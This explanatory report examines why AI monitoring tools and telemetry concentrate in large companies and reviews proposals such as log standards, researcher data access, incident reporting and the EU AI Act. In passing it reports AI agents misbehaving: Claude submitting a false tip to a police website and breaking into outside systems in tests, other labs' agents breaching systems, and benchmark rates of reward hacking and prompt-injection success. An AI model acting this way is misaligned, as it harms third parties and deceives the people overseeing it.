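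Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Nothing crashed, and the site accepted the form. It marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). This limited the harm, but also meant that no detective read the tip and asked where it had come from.

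Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police then found it in the site's records and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), where it described the effects of this and similar cases as minimal.

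The company had been searching its records for more serious incidents that summer, after finding that Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found three break-ins. The scan left out some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those.

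On September 9 Anthropic reported that this search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The false tip became known 19 days later. It doesn't contradict the report, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than a break-in. But a search for break-ins could miss the use of an ordinary web form, even to send a false statement to the police.

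## How large the gap is and what explains it

Anthropic could search its old transcripts for its models' mistakes because it had kept them. Few people outside the large companies have anything comparable, and complaints about this kind of inequality go back at least to 2015. In March and April of that year, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, spoke with three machine-learning researchers: Chris Olah, who had worked at Google, Dario Amodei of Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* records Olah's point that researchers often lacked tools for large experiments. Google had very powerful libraries for these, but many researchers outside industry had no equivalent.

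Olah was describing software for running experiments, so his remark is weak evidence about monitoring. Google has also released some of its software since then, including the data checks from TFX. Nobody seems to have measured the monitoring gap directly, by comparing the tools in companies, universities, hospitals and agencies. The closest studies rely on counts of research papers or practitioners' accounts of their work.

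### What a count of papers can show

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what companies and universities publish about AI safety. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They kept the papers whose title or abstract contained any of 23 terms, such as "safety", "bias" or "testing", which removed about half. A language model then judged which of the remaining papers were about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

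Strauss and colleagues separately searched all the generative-AI papers for keywords on high-stakes topics that matter once people are using a system. They found such topics in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
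|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring and advertising | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Accuracy is the exception to the pattern. It was the topic of 1.6% of the company papers and 0.8% of the university papers, perhaps because false answers make a product harder to sell.

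These figures are weak evidence about monitoring tools. The search terms did not include "monitoring", "drift" or "logs". A paper that tests a chatbot on invented hospital cases would count because its abstract contains the word "hospital", while a paper on detecting faults in a live chatbot might not. The sample also leaves out most work on older kinds of model, such as those for fraud and sepsis. A company that watches its models closely but publishes nothing would look the same as one that doesn't watch them. Universities have a slightly higher share of papers than companies, but this doesn't show that they are ahead in monitoring tools.

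Strauss and colleagues also had two language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation. Only about 15% to 35% of these papers dealt substantively with systems in use, for example through telemetry, user studies or live monitoring, and the share apparently differed little between companies and universities. The result is rough because both models left many papers unclassified, but it suggests that researchers in both places mostly publish tests done before release.

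### What practitioners report

For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries, most of them in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Of all respondents, 77% said they monitored their systems in production. But that includes 19% who did it by hand and 9% who relied on users to report problems, so only about half had any automatic monitoring.

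About three-quarters of those who monitored their systems had run into problems in use, compared with about half of those who didn't. People may start monitoring after something goes wrong, or those who don't monitor may not notice their problems. The group that didn't monitor had only about 20 people, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

By contrast, an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most models in production were not monitored at all, according to a summary by Naveed and colleagues. Both results can be true. If ten engineers each look after five models, and eight of them monitor only their most important one while the other two monitor none, then 80% of the engineers monitor a model but only 16% of the models are monitored. People who monitor their models may also be more willing to answer a questionnaire about monitoring.

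Neither result separates companies from universities and agencies, so the surveys measure how common monitoring is but not how large the gap is. Leest and colleagues ran focus groups only with companies, and their results show how much companies differ from one another.

| Session | Field | Employees | Stage of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Banking | Over 10,000 | Early |
| 2 | Banking (same organisation as session 1) | Over 10,000 | Early |
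| 3 | Financial technology | 1,000 to 10,000 | Advanced |
| 4 | Industrial technology | Under 1,000 | Early |
| 5 | E-commerce | Over 10,000 | Early |
| 6 | E-commerce | 1,000 to 10,000 | Intermediate |
| 7 | Banking | Over 10,000 | Intermediate |

"Early" means that a team relies mainly on manual work and basic tracking that it rarely acts on. Three of the four sessions at very large organisations were at this stage. A participant in session 6 said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", because colleagues report any output that looks odd. The teams described their own practices, and the researchers did not inspect dashboards or alarm settings. Seven sessions are also too few to generalise from, but the results are consistent with what Google found when it surveyed its own teams. The gap is probably widest between a few technology companies and almost everyone else, including large banks.

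### What academics and companies publish about monitoring

The two literature reviews that Hira Naveed led compare academic papers with grey literature, such as company websites, technical reports and unpublished papers. Naveed also led the survey of 91 practitioners, so the three studies are not independent.

In the 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues recorded who had evaluated each of 78 monitoring approaches and tools, and how.

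| Evaluation | Company teams | Academic teams |
|---|---|---|
| None, only claims | 45 | 0 |
| Public data | 11 | 0 |
| Private data | 5 | 6 |
| Live system | 6 | 3 |
| Study with users | 0 | 2 |

Academic teams look rigorous here partly because the review excluded any method that practitioners had neither developed nor used, which removes most purely academic work. The unevaluated claims in the companies' column are still striking. For example, the monitoring company Sentry advertises that over 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product and that it speeds up incident resolution by 20% to 30%, but the review classes such figures as claims without an evaluation.

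The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues was less strict about practical use. Of its 136 sources, 53% tested their ideas in a laboratory, by simulation or in an academic case study. Only 13% reported an evaluation in industry or with practitioners, and almost all of those were academic publications.

Academics and companies also focus on different problems. In the 2025 review, grey sources cited a shortage of labels (known correct answers) as a reason for their work nearly three times as often as academic papers, which often assumed that labels would be available. Many academic papers dealt with the safety of physical systems such as vehicles. By 2026 the grey sources supplied all the material on monitoring AI agents, while academic work still dealt mostly with conventional prediction. A hospital that wants to monitor a chatbot will therefore find many products with little evidence behind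 them, because much of the careful research is about other kinds of system.

### No live system to study

University researchers may produce few practical tools because most don't run a system that anyone depends on. Their prototypes have no customers, no suppliers and no old software to break. An engineer in one focus group had noticed that a model was handling far fewer cases than usual and traced the drop to an empty feature that an upstream system should have filled. A researcher who uses a public image collection will never meet this fault, because the collection has no upstream system. In the 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues suggest that industrial evaluations are rare perhaps because researchers can't find real cases to study.

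But many organisations outside industry do have live systems. Michigan Medicine, which belongs to a university, had its sepsis model, and the tax agency had its audit models. Having no live system helps to explain why academics seldom build practical monitoring tools, but not why a hospital or an agency that has one doesn't monitor it.

### No access to telemetry

Strauss and colleagues put more weight on access to data. Only AI companies hold the full records of what users asked, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the models and the results of internal tests. Outsiders work from failures that reach the press or from old collections of conversations. Researchers can sometimes partner with a company, but their access is usually tightly limited, and the company has to approve what they publish. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, even Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising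 conversations, covered only people who used the company's own app, not the businesses that build products on Claude.

Diagnosing a fault would take more than conversations, because the cause may lie in the servers, as it did with Claude's faults in 2025. A researcher could search WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, for strange answers, but might not be able to tell what caused them. Participants in NIST's workshops had similar trouble seeing inside the services they bought.

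However, organisations with excellent telemetry also fail to find their faults. Anthropic had all of these records in August 2025 and still needed weeks to find the faults in its systems. Some academics also get data, as six of the 11 evaluations by academic teams in the 2026 review used private datasets. Access therefore matters most for independent researchers and for customers whose supplier keeps the logs. An agency that runs its own model has the telemetry or could start recording it.

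### Rewards for new algorithms

In the 2015 conversation, Steinhardt described how academic careers shape research. A doctoral student who wanted a top academic job needed about 15 first-author papers, or three a year. Researchers assumed that every paper should include an experiment showing that a new algorithm scored higher than an old one. This encouraged people to work where data already existed, even though new datasets were often very valuable.

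Monitoring research is a poor fit for an academic system that rewards frequent publication. To build a useful dataset, a student might have to record data from a live model for a year, wait for the correct answers and ask engineers which alarms had been real. That work could produce a single paper. In the same year, the student could invent three drift detectors and test them all on public image datasets.

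The literature is consistent with these incentives. Naveed and colleagues found many papers that presented only a new detection method, without connecting it to the rest of the monitoring process, and excluded them from the 2025 review. Leest and colleagues list several more ambitious research ideas, including causal diagrams of how the inputs influence each other and models of how outside events change the data. None of the 37 practitioners in the focus groups had used them in production.

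However, Steinhardt was one student describing his field over a decade ago, and according to notes from Open Philanthropy, the field's problems are much smaller than those in biology. Academic incentives also can't explain why Google's product teams, who had no need to publish, didn't want automatic checks. Academic publishing also rewards some useful work. Of the nine approaches in the 2026 review that somebody had evaluated on a live system, eight appeared in academic publications, although company teams had done five of those evaluations. Without the pressure to publish, the field would probably have even less evidence about which monitors work.

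### Companies' reasons not to publish

A company's logs may contain evidence of bias, leaked personal data or manipulation that could help someone sue, and they may also help competitors. Strauss and colleagues, who work at the AI Disclosures Project and argue for more openness, call secrecy an economically rational response to these risks. They found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite a press report that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons. They add that DeepMind had also changed from a pure research laboratory into one that makes products.

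Their own figures weaken the argument about competition. Publications also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot to protect, so at least part of the decline must have another cause. Companies have also been open about their monitoring. Google, LinkedIn and Meta described their methods in detail, and Anthropic and OpenAI explained why their models had got worse.

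Those last two accounts appeared after users had complained in public. Companies have much less reason to write about faults that nobody outside noticed, so the published failures are probably an unusual sample. LinkedIn and Meta also withheld the data behind their methods, Meta partly for privacy reasons. Secrecy therefore explains a shortage of examples and data better than a shortage of methods, and some of it protects users as well as companies.

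### Too few staff and too little money

In the survey of 91 practitioners, about 31 described their difficulties with monitoring. Naveed and colleagues attributed 40% of these difficulties to extra work and cost, and another 31% to the effort of choosing measures and setting alarm limits. A further 21% concerned connecting the monitor to the rest of the system. One person complained that small systems lacked tools that needed little setup.

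Staff time is also the main cost of using free software. The four tools that the 2025 review found mentioned most often, Grafana, Prometheus, Evidently and MLflow, are all open-source. Anyone can download them, which weakens the claim that industry has tools that others lack, but each does only part of the job. A hospital might use Evidently to compare this month's patients with last year's, Prometheus to collect the results and Grafana to draw the charts. Somebody would have to connect the three to the patient records, choose the limits that trigger an alarm and respond when one goes off. A large hospital system can probably find such a person, while a small rural hospital may not employ a software engineer. The veterans' health service and the tax agency were also short of such staff.

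Money doesn't guarantee good monitoring, since even organisations with over 10,000 employees had early-stage teams. Some focus-group teams had prioritised building models over measuring their effects. Experience doesn't seem to guarantee it either, since some senior practitioners in the survey monitored by hand while some juniors had automated monitoring. No study here compares the budgets of hospitals or universities with those of companies, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is still the most convincing of the five explanations for hospitals and agencies, because it applies even when they own the system and its data. For university researchers, the lack of live systems and telemetry probably matters more.

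### Detection, diagnosis or data

Software for detecting change is not scarce. Naveed and colleagues listed 60 monitoring tools in their 2026 review, 22 of them open-source, and all seven focus groups had some way of detecting faults. Academics have also developed many detection methods. The main weakness is in detecting the changes that matter most. Only two of the review's 94 sources monitored concept drift.

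Diagnosis is harder for everyone. In five of the seven focus groups, teams had trouble tracing a fault back through the many steps that turn raw data into features. Only two had maps of those steps, which software such as dbt and Luigi can draw automatically. One saw on its map that the number of usable cases had fallen, checked the filters one by one and soon found the cause. In the survey of 91, about 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week. Yet research has concentrated on detection. In the 2025 review, detecting a decline in a model's performance made up 19% of the goals stated in the sources, and diagnosis made up 5%.

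When the survey asked practitioners what they would like to improve, only 7% of their choices were for diagnosis (explanations of causes), compared with 19% for automatic setup. Recommended fixes and automatic repairs received another 22%, so there is considerable demand for help after an alarm, but many teams are still struggling to get a monitor running.

Companies also lack good diagnostic tools, so these tools can't explain most of the gap between companies and everyone else. The larger difference is in data. A company that builds its own model can record the model's inputs, keep every version and ask the upstream team what changed. A hospital that buys a model may be unable to do any of this, even if it installs the same software.

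Only 8% of the difficulties reported in the survey concerned poor data or missing labels, which seems to contradict this. But the people who answered that question already monitored their systems, so they presumably had enough data to start. An organisation whose supplier keeps the logs might never have enough.

Some of the missing data is cheap to produce. For example, a hospital can pay doctors to review a sample of a model's old alerts, but only if it saved those alerts and the model's inputs.

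## Proposals for sharing tools, data and failure reports

A hospital that saves its alerts can have doctors check them, but it can't see other hospitals' alerts or its supplier's logs. People have proposed sharing such records for at least a decade. The White House (2016) received 161 responses when it asked the public how the United States should prepare for artificial intelligence. The collection its science office published, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (OSTP, 2016), contains early versions of several current proposals.

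The XPRIZE Foundation wrote that private industry was creating powerful tools for particular fields and that government could help spread them across social services. Boeing wanted transport agencies to collect black-box recordings of disasters and, more importantly, of near-disasters that a pilot had averted. Companies would have to use these recordings when designing self-driving vehicles. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan suggested that some kinds of system should have to log every decision and the reasoning behind it. Google's response, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes in part, favoured engineering research that would give the creators of AI systems better tools. Such tools would help Google's engineers more than a hospital that buys a finished model.

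### Free tools and a common format for logs

Software is the easiest thing to share, as Google did with its data checks, but a small organisation may have nobody to set it up. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, note that studies of practitioners mostly recruit people from large technology companies and universities because they are easier to reach. Tool-makers who rely on these studies may know little about what a public agency needs.

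A common log format would make monitors easier to connect. Connecting them accounted for about a fifth of the difficulties in the survey of 91 practitioners. OpenObserve's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* gives an example in which three programs record the model's name in fields called "model", "llm_model_name" and "openai.request.model". A chart that uses only one of these names omits the calls recorded under the other two.

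OpenTelemetry is writing a shared list of names for the fields that programs use to record calls to language models. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a program records each call as a span, a timed record of one operation. The span's name gives the operation and the model, and other fields hold details such as the supplier and the number of tokens. For an agent, the program also records each tool call, so an engineer can follow a task from the first request to the last action.

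A shared format also makes it easier to change monitoring products. Anhaia (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, notes that two of the best-known brands for monitoring language models attracted buyers within months of each other. ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026, and Cisco announced in April that it intended to buy Galileo. If a new owner dropped a product, a hospital whose records followed the shared format could move them to another product.

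The format is still changing, however. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has the status "Development", and Greptime (2026) lists changes in five consecutive releases. One release renamed the field for the model's supplier. A chart that still used the old name would show no calls, even though the model was working normally. To avoid this, OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing software not to switch to a newer version by default. But two hospitals can then use different versions of the same standard and have incompatible records. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21.

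Free tools and a common format mainly address the shortage of staff and money, one of the five explanations for the gap. They also make logs easier to share, but can't make a supplier share them. Under the conventions, recording prompts and answers is optional because this text may contain personal data. A hospital could therefore follow the conventions and still be unable to find out why a chat tool left an allergy out of a summary.

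### Access to companies' logs

Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to give outsiders structured access to telemetry from high-risk uses. Each company would offer three feeds through a secure connection: event logs, step-by-step traces of the system's operations, and manifests listing each model's version, training methods and known limitations. Verified academics could see limited samples, and accredited auditors could see more after signing a confidentiality agreement. Regulators could demand data, much as a court can with a subpoena.

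If these records had existed in August 2025, when Claude sometimes put Thai words into English answers, a researcher could have searched the event logs for answers that mixed alphabets. The traces could then have shown that those answers came from servers with one type of chip. If the manifest had also shown that the model hadn't changed that week, the researcher would have suspected a fault in the servers.

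Privacy is probably the hardest obstacle, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Strauss and colleagues suggest protecting the event logs with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether the data include a particular person. If D and D′ are two sets of logs that differ by one person, the probability of publishing any result R must satisfy:

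P(R | D) ≤ e^ε × P(R | D′)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, adding one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. If the company publishes a count in which each person appears at most once, the standard method adds random noise that changes the count by about 10 on average. A fault that affected 5,000 people would still be visible, but one that affected six would be hidden by the noise. Noisy counts also leave out the exact prompts an engineer would need to reproduce the fault.

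Traces could also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company divides work among its servers, and any log could become evidence in a lawsuit. Different levels of access would help protect trade secrets. To address the legal risk, Strauss and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that share data and researchers who study it. They compare this to US banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions to a unit of the Treasury, penalises them if they don't, and shields them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

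The banking rules are a precedent for giving access to regulators but not to researchers, because banks report to the government in secret and may not even reveal that a report exists. A safe harbour for AI companies would also have to protect them for sharing logs without excusing the harm those logs reveal. Otherwise, a patient injured by a chatbot might be unable to sue because the company had disclosed its mistake.

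Strauss and colleagues also think companies could provide access with minimal effort, because the leading monitoring tools already write their traces in JSON, a common format for structured data. This seems too optimistic. Tools that use JSON can still give the same field different names, and someone would have to remove personal details from the records.

### The precedent of social media

The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data safe and need it to study a systemic risk, such as a threat to elections or public health. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform.

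The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to give the researcher what the study needs. The regulator decides. AI companies could use the same procedure for disputes over telemetry, so that a company couldn't end a study merely by calling its logs confidential.

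This route to private data opened only in October 2025. Experience with the law's older rules on public data, such as posts that anyone can read, suggests that a right of access may not be enough. In December 2025, more than two years after those rules began to apply to the largest platforms, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers to collect the data independently.

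Such access would address two explanations for the gap, the lack of telemetry and companies' reasons for secrecy. It would also give academics new datasets to publish about, which might change their incentives a little. A small hospital would benefit less, because it needs its own logs more than samples of other people's conversations, and it has to get those logs through its contract with its supplier.

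### Testing models from outside

Researchers can test a model without seeing any of its logs. On December 1, 2026, the safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of results from 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with the chip-maker Nvidia. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and lets others reuse the results. It also tests models privately for AI labs, a conflict of interest for which it has published a policy. Nvidia's models did badly in some of the tests, so the partnership evidently didn't secure them good scores.

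One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Even the lowest rate matters because an agent may have many chances to cheat in a day's work, as Gray Swan warns in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. With 50 chances a day, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would do so two or three times a week.

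The results depend heavily on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% in CheatBench, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. In both tests, Gemini and Grok models cheated far more than Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models had the four lowest rates in Gray Swan's test, but Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3 had the two lowest in CheatBench, though the tests may have covered different OpenAI models.

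A model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Two Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open models.

Outside testing can be done without asking a company for access to private conversations, and it partly makes up for the lack of telemetry. It also saves staff time at organisations that are choosing among models. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, has in mind organisations that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own servers.

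But an outside test can easily miss a fault in the service around the model. Anthropic's own benchmarks missed one when its software misrouted a small share of requests, and an outside tester would also have had no server records to diagnose it with. As Gray Swan points out, much of the data from the labs' own safety tests remains private, so outsiders often can't compare their results with the labs' either.

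### Pooling reports of failures

In spring 2020, each hospital using Epic's sepsis model had to discover for itself that the share of patients with alerts was rising. The others could have learned what to check from a report by the first hospital to notice. In *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them*, Rotner, Hodge and Danley (2020) argue for sharing such information, because one organisation's failure can help another anticipate or prevent its own. They add that people find planning for failure uncomfortable and so avoid talking about it.

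The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event. Most of the reports come from the press, which seldom hears about silent failures such as a field filled with zeros in a bank's fraud model.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends comprehensive tracking and mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (Mitchell, 2025). The centre takes a surge in harmful incidents as a sign that prevention may be falling short. A count alone is weak evidence for this. If the use of AI tripled while incidents doubled, incidents per use would fall by a third. To calculate a rate, a database would need figures on how often people used each system, which usually only the supplier has.

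The people who run incident databases also have to agree on what to count. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, separates accidents, attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse in his slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards institute. One event can belong to two categories, as when a model answers a dangerous request it should have refused, which is both misuse and a security incident. Two databases could therefore hold the same reports and publish different totals, which is one reason for his interest in common data fields.

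NIST published its report on the workshop in November 2026. More than 400 people took part, and many of their concerns were about evidence. The supplier, a reseller or a cloud company may hold the records an investigator needs, according to ExecutiveGov. Participants wanted common formats for reports, and contracts that include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and a commitment to preserve evidence. The same prompt can produce different answers, so without good records an investigator may never reproduce a failure. But the prompts and answers in those records may contain sensitive information, and participants did not resolve this conflict.

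NIST plans to set up a "community of interest" in which organisations would exchange lessons and practise responding to simulated incidents. NIST would use what they learn to update its guidance on keeping logs and handling incidents. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines. A hospital that joined could learn what to ask its supplier, but the plan wouldn't require the supplier to answer.

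A voluntary reporting scheme already exists for developers of the most capable agents. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published practices for when an agent takes significant actions outside its instructions during training or testing. The agencies ask developers to report such incidents and near misses to NIST and the National Security Agency and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

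In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is mainly for the labs, although about half of the known incidents reached somebody else's systems. OpenAI notified Australia of its agent's breach of a Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. The executive advises organisations to keep their own access logs long enough to investigate such cases. The advice is sensible, though Mitiga may profit from it. The Philadelphia police, for example, could find Claude's false tip because their site had kept it.

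A stronger proposal, a bill Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026, would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no power to regulate.

Pooled reports would give researchers without a live system some real failures to study. Mandatory reporting would make it harder for companies to keep failures secret. Neither would help much where nobody is monitoring, because an organisation can't report a failure it hasn't noticed.

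### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act combines reporting with a duty to monitor. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to plan how to monitor the system and to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Some of this data may come from customers.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. These include deaths, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline depends on the incident.

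| Incident | Longest time allowed after learning of it |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A provider that needs more time to investigate can send an incomplete report first.

The time limits would have made little difference to the false tip in Philadelphia, even if it had counted as serious, because most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. So Article 72 could matter more than Article 73 for silent failures. But Article 72 lets providers match their monitoring to the technology and the risks, and a provider that checks very little may find few failures to report.

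The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. This could save evidence that many of them now discard. But six months may be too short when the correct answers take a year to arrive, as they often do for loans and tax audits. Organisations would still have to ask the supplier for any logs it holds.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, including medical devices. For medical devices, Article 73 will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because the laws on devices already require manufacturers to report injuries.

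These duties address companies' secrecy and, through the rules on logs, some of the missing telemetry. But they could make the staff shortage worse. A large supplier can hire people to write monitoring plans, while a small one may have to take an engineer away from monitoring to write them.

### Shared services for small organisations

The American College of Radiology, a professional body for doctors who work with medical images, argued in its 2016 response to the White House that medicine already had ways to pool data, since clinical trials and registries had long collected records from many hospitals while protecting patients' privacy. The college had begun to support AI research by its members and partners, using the systems it ran for clinical imaging studies. It also suggested that professional bodies could validate or certify algorithms. It now runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares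 the output of imaging software with radiologists' reports and lets hospitals compare their results with others'.

A similar service for sepsis alerts could work without collecting patients' records. Each hospital would install a program that calculated a few daily figures, such as the share of patients with an alert and the share of records with no blood count. The program would send only those figures to a central team, which would look for unusual changes and phone the hospital about any it found. Every few months, doctors at each hospital would review a random sample of records to estimate how many sepsis cases the model had missed.

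The rural hospital with 33 sepsis cases a year can't measure its model's recall precisely. If the true recall is 60%, the standard error is about 8.5 percentage points. Pooling 30 such hospitals would give 990 cases and reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points. But if the model stopped working completely at one of the 30, the pooled recall would fall only from 60% to 58%, which could easily be chance. The central team would still have to look at each hospital separately, using figures that don't depend on rare cases. A sudden rise in missing blood counts, for example, would be visible within days.

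Comparing hospitals would also help with diagnosis, because the same data would be missing from a single hospital's records whether the fault was local or the supplier's. If blood counts disappeared from the records of all 30 hospitals on the day of a software update, the supplier would be the likely cause, but if they disappeared at only one, its staff should look for a local fault.

Hospitals differ in their patients and settings, however, and a distant team may mistake the change in patients after a new cancer ward opens for a fault in the model. Staff at the hospital would still have to explain such changes and decide whether to switch the alerts off. Hospitals could share the work of writing the software, keeping it running and learning each supplier's product. That would directly address the shortage of staff, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*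 also lists among the main barriers.

Federal agencies could share work in the same way. If ten agencies use the same supplier's language model, one team could send it a fixed set of questions every morning and tell all ten when the answers changed. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data hidden from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Hidden questions are useful because a supplier can't train its model on them. Each agency would still need somebody who understood its cases. In its 2016 response, Google's sister company X argued that governments should build technical expertise in the agencies that regulate each field.

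The usual proposal for universities is public computing. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models from government and company partners. This lowers researchers' expenses, but computing is seldom the main obstacle to monitoring ordinary prediction models. LinkedIn, for example, trained its monitor on a laptop. Computing matters more for language models, because grading a million conversations takes a lot of it.

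Public computing could also give researchers a live system. A university could run an open-weight model for its staff and students and, with their consent, keep logs of every prompt, software version and server setting. Its researchers could then study real faults from the first complaint to the repair. They would miss faults that appear only under the traffic of millions of users, and they would need engineers to keep the system running.
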